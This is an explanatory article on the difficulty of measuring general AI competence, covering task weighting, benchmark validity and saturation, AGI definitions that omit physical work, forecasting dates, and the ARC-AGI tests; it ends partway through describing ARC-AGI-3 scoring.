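# Why general AI competence is hard to measure across digital and physical tasks, and what is measured instead

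## What a claim of general competence asserts, and why it cannot be tested directly

In artificial intelligence (AI), general competence is the ability to do well across a very wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody prepared the system for. Developers, investors and governments regularly make claims about it, often calling it artificial general intelligence (AGI). No instrument measures it, so evaluators score a system on a limited set of tasks and infer how well it would do on others.

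The vocabulary for that inference comes mostly from statistics and psychological testing. A *task population* is the full set of tasks that a claim is about, each weighted by how much it counts. If someone claims that a system can do an office assistant's job, the population is everything office assistants do, weighted perhaps by the hours they spend on each task. A *task suite* is the set of tasks the system is given, such as 200 emails to answer and some spreadsheets to correct. When researchers publish a suite with a fixed scoring rule, they usually call it a benchmark. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for something that cannot be measured directly, as an exam mark is for knowledge of chemistry.

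Evaluators often compare a model's score with a *human baseline*, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. The comparison depends heavily on which people are tested. *AI Model Evaluations*, a catalogue of benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, experts with PhDs reach 65% and skilled non-experts reach 34% even with web access. A model that scores 50% is therefore above "human level" if the baseline is the non-experts, but below it if the baseline is the experts.

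### How the weights change the answer

*Digital tasks*, such as drafting a contract, need only a computer. *Physical tasks*, such as changing a tyre, require acting on objects or moving through the world. The same system can get very different overall scores depending on how much weight each kind of task is given. Suppose a system passes 90% of digital tasks and 10% of physical ones. It scores 90% if only digital tasks count, 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 58% if digital tasks make up 60% of the task population, and 38% if they make up 35%.

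Weights can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival system passes 70% of digital tasks and 50% of physical ones.

| Share of digital tasks in the population | First system (90% digital, 10% physical) | Rival (70% digital, 50% physical) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 70% |
| 60% | 58% | 62% |
| 35% | 38% | 57% |

The first system scores higher overall only if digital tasks make up more than two thirds of the total. No experiment on either system can determine what that share should be, because the weighting is part of what the claim means. Counting tasks by hours worked, wages paid or number of distinct activities would give different shares. Many definitions of general AI leave out physical tasks, which avoids the problem.

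Ordinary exams also weight subjects implicitly. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. A plain average over all questions therefore gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, though nobody has argued that law is the better sign of general ability.

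*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality formally. Let *T* be the set of tasks, *Q* a probability distribution that weights them, and *f*(*t*) a model's performance on task *t*, from 0 to 1. The model's generality is its expected performance, E[*f*(*t*)], when *t* is drawn from *Q*. A benchmark instead aggregates *f*(*t*) over a fixed subset *S*. Dhar and colleagues favour the expectation because any fixed subset becomes outdated, and they write that it requires only a diverse and representative sample of tasks. Getting such a sample is most of the difficulty, because it requires knowing *Q*.

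They also warn against relying on the average alone. Two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, a difference a user would want to know about. They propose plotting success against difficulty and looking at the shape of the curve.

### From a score to a claim

If a system solves 85% of a suite of 500 bookkeeping problems, an evaluator has to make two inferences to conclude that it is generally competent.

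The first inference is from those 500 problems to other bookkeeping problems of the same kind. It assumes that the 500 are a fair sample, that the system did not meet them or near copies of them in training, and that the scoring rule rewards correct bookkeeping rather than skill at producing the required answer format. These are questions of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A mathematics exam in French has poor construct validity for a pupil who reads little French. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AI using AIME, an American mathematics contest that many evaluators reuse. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME would therefore not predict how well it handles large numbers, which language models struggle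 with.

The second inference is from the kinds of task in the suite, such as bookkeeping, to the whole task population. To make it, the evaluator must assume either that the suite covers every important kind of task in the right proportions, or that ability on the untested kinds rises and falls with ability on the tested ones.

General competence cannot be tested directly because evaluators have no way to draw a random sample of all tasks. The number of tasks is not the main obstacle. A thousand tasks drawn at random would fix a system's overall pass rate to within about three percentage points, however many tasks there were, just as pollsters estimate the opinion of a whole country from about a thousand people. But pollsters have lists of households or telephone numbers to draw from, and nobody has a list of tasks, which come and go with jobs and tools. Worse, the definition of general competence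 includes tasks that nobody prepared the system for, and once an evaluator publishes such a task, developers can prepare for it.

### Whether any benchmark can stand for "general" ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argued that no benchmark can capture general ability. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world, opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Raji and colleagues set AGI aside and examined a more modest claim, that a benchmark can capture general ability within vision or within language. If that claim fails, it is even harder to defend the claim that a benchmark can capture general ability across all domains.

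ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, took its categories almost entirely from WordNet, a database of English words that linguists had built for another purpose. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tests, began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, which were then filtered largely on practical grounds such as licensing problems and awkward formats. Yet in January 2021 Microsoft described beating the human baseline on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, as a milestone "toward general AI".

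Raji and colleagues' evidence about how builders choose tasks is a much stronger argument against general benchmarks than their objection that every benchmark is finite and specific. A random sample of voters is also finite and specific, yet polls work because the sample is random. A collection of conveniently available tasks doesn't support inferences about tasks outside it, and making the collection bigger doesn't help. Raji and colleagues similarly concluded that expanding benchmarks would not solve the problem. They wanted benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks, and other methods, such as audits, adversarial tests and error analysis, for broader questions.

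AI systems have changed much more since 2021 than the way tests are built. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each one, they recorded what it was meant to measure, how its authors chose and scored the tasks, and what they claimed.

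Most of the papers, 78.2%, defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some papers, 12.3%, took their items solely from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part; 17.1% used random sampling at least in part. Only 32.4% compared results with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half, 53.4%, offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

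These figures describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be sound even if its paper doesn't justify it. Coding the papers also required judgement. On a sample of 46 papers that two reviewers read, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most quoted, and tests that need audio or video. Even so, these limits are unlikely to account fully for the sampling figures. If most builders do not sample at random from a defined set of tasks, the first inference is weak for most benchmarks, and so is the second, which depends on it.

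### Why a person's score carries further than a model's

Universities and employers rely on short exams, which work tolerably well for people partly because those who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that a single common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of cognitive tests. People also share many abilities that exams don't check. An examiner who passes a pharmacist on a written exam assumes that the pharmacist can pick up a bottle and notice that it is leaking, but can't assume that a language model can do either.

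On published benchmarks, models' scores correlate more strongly than people's, contrary to what one might expect. Krakauer found that one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Taken at face value, these numbers would mean that a model's exam results predict its other abilities better than a person's do.

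Krakauer gives several reasons to doubt that reading. Each new model improves on its predecessors at everything, so scores on different tests rise together over time. Height and vocabulary correlate for the same reason among children aged four to fourteen, but height would be a poor guide to vocabulary among children of the same age. The models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and laboratories optimise against known benchmarks, which has no counterpart in the psychological testing of people. When Krakauer split the models by release period and used four tests, the common factor explained 92% of the variation for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% for those from September 2024 on. The later group has only four models, far too few to establish a trend.

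The correlations may also partly reflect how the tests are built. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it was meant to measure. If the labels are meaningful, two reasoning tests should rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. A shared answer format (multiple choice, exact-match free response, or free response graded by another model) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of overall model ability before comparing, so a real broad ability may still explain much of the pattern. This matters for the second inference because a broad ability might carry over to new kinds of task, whereas skill with a format would not. All of these tests consist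 of questions answered on a computer, so even strong correlations between their scores do not show whether a high-scoring system can handle a leaking bottle.

Sühr and colleagues raise a more basic objection to giving models tests designed for people. Test designers calibrate an exam on a particular population. In the simplest version, the score on item *i* is

*Xᵢ* = *αᵢ* + *λᵢξ* + *εᵢ*

where *ξ* is the hidden trait, *λᵢ* is how strongly the item reflects it, *αᵢ* is a constant and *εᵢ* is noise. Designers estimate the *λᵢ* from people's answers. Applying the exam to a model and reading the result in the same way assumes *measurement invariance*: that people and models with the same level of the trait would produce the same distribution of scores. Without evidence for that, Sühr and colleagues argue, the number resembles a pulse reading from a heart monitor strapped to a robot arm. Their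 worked case is a personality questionnaire, but the logic covers ability tests as well. It does not stop anyone from reporting that a model answered 90% of the questions correctly. It stops them from concluding that the model has whatever a person with 90% has.

A language model may also have trained on the test questions and their answers, which is more exposure than a student gets from working through past papers. Bean and colleagues note that on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, models score significantly lower on new questions of the same type, probably because the original questions had leaked into training data. They add that this is likely even when developers act in good faith. Once a benchmark becomes popular, researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on it, so over time their methods become fitted to that benchmark.

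Models also fail where people would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary problems, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five solved 96–98% on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a problem. Some of that drop is expected, since four independent attempts at 97% all succeed only about 89% of the time. But a person's attempts are not independent in this way. Someone who can count the mugs in one picture can nearly always count them in the next, so examiners rarely ask twice. High scores also do not guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

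### Saturation

Even a valid test stops distinguishing between systems once their scores get close enough to its ceiling, a point called *saturation*. MMLU, on which random guessing earns 25%, reached saturation within about five years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which puts the practical ceiling near 93%. Leading models all score between 88% and 93%, so the differences between them could be noise, and AI companies have stopped reporting the score.

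MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, helped to create a harder replacement, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in early 2025. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. One question requires a translation of ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone, and another requires the number of paired tendons that a particular bone supports in a hummingbird (Riemer and Peter, 2026).

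Lee reports that the best model scored 13.4% when the exam was released, and that by April 2026 the leader, Google's Gemini 3.1, scored 44.7%. Artificial Analysis now lists the original exam as "legacy" and uses HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on HLE-Diamond and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Like MMLU before it, GPQA Diamond has become saturated, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its combined index in September for that reason.

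Replacing tests in this way keeps the leading models distinguishable, but it also changes what the scores measure. Humanity's Last Exam targeted the limits of what AI systems could do at the time. Its questions are useful for ranking strong models, but they don't represent academic work as a whole, most of which is much easier. The scores of 13.4% in early 2025 and 44.7% in April 2026 are therefore not estimates of how much academic work a model could do.

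## Definitions of general AI that leave out physical work

Any definition of AGI covers a chosen set of tasks, and many current definitions include only cognitive tasks, meaning those that need no body. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several definitions that forecasters use. One requires a system to match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and another requires it to match a well-educated adult across core cognitive domains. A system could meet either definition without being able to do simple physical tasks, such as carrying a cup across a room.

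### Google DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, classifies AI systems by performance and generality. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper separates narrow systems, which do one clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

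A system must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks to count as Competent AGI. The percentile is measured among adults who have the relevant skill, so a model's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate English speakers. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI and listed no system as Competent AGI.

"Levels of AGI" leaves physical tasks out of its definition because most earlier definitions did so and because physical capabilities seemed to lag behind the rest. The paper says a system may need a body to learn some things about the world, in which case robotics would matter as a route to AGI. It also says physical skill makes a system more general, but it does not require that skill for AGI.

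The lag in robotics is a weak reason to leave physical work out of a definition of general AI, because an evaluator who wants to know how general a system is should want the score to reflect its failures at physical work. Precedent is a better reason, though it is less clear than it seems. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which seems to include physical work such as plumbing. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robotics, because the company shut its robotics division in 2021. Their grid counts physical systems when they are narrow. For example, a fully self-driving car would be a Virtuoso or Superhuman narrow AI.

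Morris and colleagues deliberately did not propose a benchmark. They did not specify which tasks make up the general column, what share of them a system must pass or whether any are compulsory, so placing a system on the grid takes considerable judgement. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who replaced the two columns with five levels of generality. Their top level covers every human cognitive task in every domain but still excludes physical tasks.

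Google DeepMind's successor, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), is closer to a test plan. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would give the same private tasks for each faculty to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report the percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty. The paper contains only hypothetical profiles, because good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

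This framework includes physical skill but gives it little space. It lists motor control in a single line under generation, alongside text, speech and computer control. It mentions touch, smell and temperature only briefly, though it notes that they could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking. If evaluators simply combine all the task scores within a faculty such as generation, high scores for writing could partly offset an inability to pick up objects.

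### Ten domains worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to have cognitive abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems in ten domains, each worth 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together.

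| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each domain splits into smaller items. In retrieval, both models got four of the six points for producing ideas fluently and none of the four for avoiding invented facts. People grade the items by hand using the best tests available at the time, so two graders may reach different totals. The project page from Hendrycks and colleagues gives totals only for these two models, and the 57% score does not describe a system from late 2026.

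Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. If those three subjects carried half the weight instead of 30%, its total would rise from 57% to 68%.

Adding up the points also assumes that strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and a zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the score for each domain. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that in people, an extreme deficit in one domain typically causes significant impairment. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would put GPT-5 at zero because at least one of its scores is zero.

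Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors" (its moving parts and sense organs). If their definition had an eleventh domain for movement and touch, with the same weight as the others, a system that scored zero on it would lose only one eleventh of its overall score. The most it could reach would be 91%, and GPT-5 would drop from 57% to 52%.

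### Definitions that need a body

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested in 2010 that a machine should be able to enter a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the kitchen, recognise a coffee machine it had never seen, find the coffee and a mug, and work out how to use the machine. Most adults could do this. Kitchens differ enough that nobody can rehearse the exact task, as a test of general competence requires. But it is still one task, and a company could conceivably build a robot that makes coffee in any kitchen and does nothing else.

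The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus included a version of the coffee test in a list of five tasks. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), his definition requires a single system to succeed at three or more of them. Morris and colleagues list the tasks as understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Only cooking is physical, so a system could meet the definition without doing any physical work.

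The forecasting site Metaculus hosts a question with no such way out. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set four conditions that one system must meet. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a prediction market, gives them in full:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to unmask it
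- answer at least 90% of MMLU questions correctly on average, and at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people

The system must also be unified enough to, for example, describe its progress while it builds the car, so developers can't just combine four specialized systems.

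MMLU is already saturated, so the MMLU condition is within reach. The physical condition is lenient because it requires only one demonstration and assumes the system is given "appropriate actuators". In effect, it tests whether the system can control suitable hardware, and passing would not show that the same system could change a tyre.

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is an easier companion question that leaves out robotics. Its conditions involve a less demanding Turing test, a test of identifying what ambiguous pronouns refer to, a school mathematics exam and a video game.

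### How far the wording moves the date

In 2026 the median Metaculus forecast was September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one. In October 2025 the medians had been August 2027 and October 2033, so the gap shrank from about six years to about three, almost entirely because the forecast for the general system moved earlier. Some of the gap probably comes from the general system's harder Turing test rather than the model car task.

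Surveys of AI researchers have produced much larger gaps. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. One question was about when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another was about when they could do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave even odds by 2047 for tasks but by 2116 for occupations. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. An earlier round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had the same problem, with full automation of labour forecast in 122 years and machines that could do every task forecast decades sooner.

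Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have pictured physical manipulation when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Their data give this explanation only limited support. When asked for an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56). Healthcare involves plenty of physical work, but no manual trades appear among the top five groups. Thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon or truck driver, may also have led respondents to predict later dates.

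The format of a question can change forecasts even when the definition stays the same. On the question about tasks, researchers who named a year for a given probability forecast a 50% chance within 17 years, while those who named a probability for a given year forecast a 50% chance within 34 years.

Small changes in the threshold also affect forecasts. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and the same chance that it could do 99% of them within 50 years. Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group that included many junior AI professionals, and half of that group expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

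Forecasters can even give a later date for general AI when its definition excludes physical tasks than when it includes them. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute polled its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the poll defined general AI as an AI that outperforms top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The median date was 2050.

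| Forecast | What the system must do | Physical tasks included? | Even odds or median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2026 | Four digital tests | No | 2027 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Three digital tests and a model car | One | 2030 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task | Yes | 2047 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks, at top-expert level | No | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation | Yes | 2116 |

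Changing the wording of the question moves the forecast date by decades, but these forecasts can't show how much of that difference is due to physical work. Finding out would require asking similar people two questions that differ only in whether physical tasks count. The dates may well be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred.

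### How much work is digital

The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. They used surveys in which workers describe their occupations, and ruled out an occupation if, for example, its workers handled objects, operated vehicles or spent every day outdoors.

If these figures are used as a proxy for the digital share of work, the first system in the earlier example, which passes 90% of digital tasks and 10% of physical ones, would score 40% weighted by jobs and 47% weighted by wages. Both shares are below half, so a system that outperformed people only in these jobs would not outperform them at "most economically valuable work", the standard in OpenAI's charter.

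Working from home is only a rough stand-in for digital work, however. Dingel and Neiman classify nearly all teaching jobs as doable from home, although looking after a classroom of six-year-olds is not a digital task. They classify nursing as not doable from home, although nurses spend part of each shift on records. Counting digital tasks could therefore give a higher or lower figure than counting jobs. Any cut-off for calling a job digital is also somewhat arbitrary. In OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, an occupation counts as digital if at least 60% of its tasks are.

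The estimate also leaves out unpaid work such as cooking and caring for relatives, much of which is physical. Another problem is that AI may change the wage weights. If software makes bookkeeping cheap, bookkeeping will account for a smaller share of wages, and a system that does it well will get less credit.

### The case for the restriction, and the replies

Cost is the most practical argument for testing only digital tasks. For the same money, a digital test suite can include far more tasks than a physical one. An evaluator can send the same spreadsheet to fifty models and fifty accountants under nearly the same conditions, and repeat the test a month later. A plumbing test needs robots, pipes and someone to clean up between attempts, and two laboratories with different robots would struggle to compare results.

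Critics can accept that physical work is costly to test and still reject a definition of general AI that leaves it out. The cost is a good reason to test physical work less often, but that work is still just as large a part of what people do. A score based only on digital tasks can be precise, but it covers only those tasks, just as a telephone poll covers only people with telephones.

Hendrycks and colleagues' argument about actuators is more principled. It seems wrong to mark down a model that correctly plans how to fold a shirt but has a gripper too weak to hold the cloth. But much of physical skill depends on software. Judging how hard to grip a wet glass, and adjusting when it slips, requires perception and control that better motors alone would not provide.

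Burnell and colleagues argue that evaluators should test a system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because isolating the core model is becoming impractical. They are discussing software, but their argument also weakens the case for separating a model from the machine it controls. If a search engine can count as part of the system, it is hard to see why a robot arm cannot. *Physical AI* (2026) goes further and includes reliable action in the physical world in its goal, "Physical AGI", which must work across different tasks, environments and bodies.

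Defenders of these definitions can answer that physical skill deserves a separate test. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which proposes another cognitive score, concedes that a system could get 95% and still lack motor control, and calls for a separate assessment of physical abilities. Two scores would give a reader more information than one blended score, but somebody would still have to decide how to weigh them to judge general competence.

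An AI system with no body could do a large part of AI research, because researchers write code, run experiments and read results on computers. It could then speed up the development of its successors. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that "superhuman AI researchers" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term to mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI.

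This argument is nearly decisive for someone worried about how fast AI will advance, because physical tasks would only dilute the measure they need. But it supports measuring AI research, which is a much narrower set of tasks than everything that can be done on a computer. Faster research might also produce better robots, in which case a high digital score would be evidence about what later systems may do physically, not about what the tested system can do now.

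The most serious objection to leaving out physical work is that this restriction can be lost when people repeat a claim. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from US occupations. They project that, if recent trends persist, models will complete most text-based tasks with 88–97% success by 2030, at minimally sufficient quality. If someone repeats that projection without the words "text-based", it becomes a forecast that most work will be automated.

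Hendrycks and colleagues try to prevent this confusion by using "AGI" for the cognitive kind of general AI and "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. But the distinction is lost when people use "AGI" without defining it, as they often do. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its predictions for the following year with "AGI 2027" and, as Jason Lee points out, doesn't define the term. Readers therefore can't tell whether a system that can't make coffee would fulfill the prediction.

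## ARC-AGI: testing whether a system can learn something new

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system works out the rules of puzzles and small games it should never have seen before. Most benchmarks count how many tasks that matter a system can do, whereas these puzzles and games have no practical value. They target the ability to learn something new, a part of general competence that familiar tasks can't reveal.

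### Intelligence as efficient learning

The tests grew out of an argument that the AI researcher François Chollet made in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected to judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games, because developers can produce that skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A chess program that has played millions of games may beat a person who has played a hundred, but the result doesn't show which of them would learn a new game faster.

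Chollet therefore defined intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*: how much skill a system gains relative to the knowledge it starts with and the practice it gets. In simplified form,

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system's practice covered. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at an equally unfamiliar game, but the first needed 20 units of knowledge and practice and the second 200. An ordinary benchmark would give them the same score, but the first is ten times as intelligent on Chollet's measure.

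Chollet's full definition of intelligence uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. No procedure can compute that length in general, so nobody can calculate a real system's intelligence under this definition. Chollet published a practical proxy alongside it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, which is meant to keep prior knowledge and experience roughly constant across test-takers. The puzzles require only basic notions that people have from very early in life, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical, and each puzzle gives only a handful of examples to learn from.

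### A grid puzzle

One of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles shows five pairs of grids. Each input is a 3×3 grid with some cells coloured, and each output is a 9×9 grid. This is one of the pairs, with # for a coloured cell and a dot for a black one:

```
Input        Output

# . #        # . #   . . .   # . #
. . .        . . .   . . .   . . .
. # .        . # .   . . .   . # .

. . .   . . .   . . .
             . . .   . . .   . . .
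             . . .   . . .   . . .

             . . .   # . #   . . .
             . . .   . . .   . . .
             . . .   . # .   . . .
```

The output splits into nine blocks, one for each cell of the input. If the input cell is coloured, its block contains a copy of the whole input, and if the cell is black, its block is entirely black. The other four pairs follow the same rule with different patterns. The solver then gets a new 3×3 input and must produce all 81 cells of the output correctly.

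*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and an annual competition. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the grid format but often requires applying several rules at once or in sequence. Those puzzles take people about 300 seconds.

### How scores rose on the grid puzzles

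Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for about five years. The winning program in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models bigger did little to raise scores, but they jumped when developers built models that reason at length before answering. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

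Scores were low again on ARC-AGI-2. The released version of OpenAI's o3, which differed from the preview, scored 3% in May 2025 (Chollet et al., 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). By December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November, so this version of the benchmark is now close to saturation too.

Some of that rise probably came from practice. The foundation believes that leading models trained, deliberately or not, on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles. A program can check a puzzle's answer, so a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on its own successful reasoning, millions of times over. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt presented grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as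 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. The model had evidently seen ARC material, though it's unclear from this how much of its score came from that.

A much smaller model offers stronger evidence that developers can train a system to do well on these puzzles without making it generally capable. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. That is close to Opus 4.5's score, though on a different set of puzzles, and the model is far too small to be a general assistant. *PotARCin* (2026) argues that a model that produces the right grid on ARC-AGI-1 may not have learned the rule well enough to reuse it in closely related problems.

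### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 short games, of which 110 are not public. The player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing explains the controls or the goal. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes tu93, a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols. Grid puzzles supply worked examples, but a newcomer to this game has to experiment to find out what the actions do, what counts as winning and which things on the screen are dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a run that allowed it to write and execute code, started with navigation and wrote a maze solver. It then added rules for combat, modelled how the patrols moved, and wrote a script to check its predictions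 against what happened.

To measure how well people do, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They got no instructions and one attempt per game, with a suggested limit of 20 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48%.

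The score measures how few actions a system needs. For each level, the foundation takes the people who completed it and uses roughly the median number of actions as the human baseline, *h*. A system that completes the level in *a* actions scores

(*h* / *a*)²

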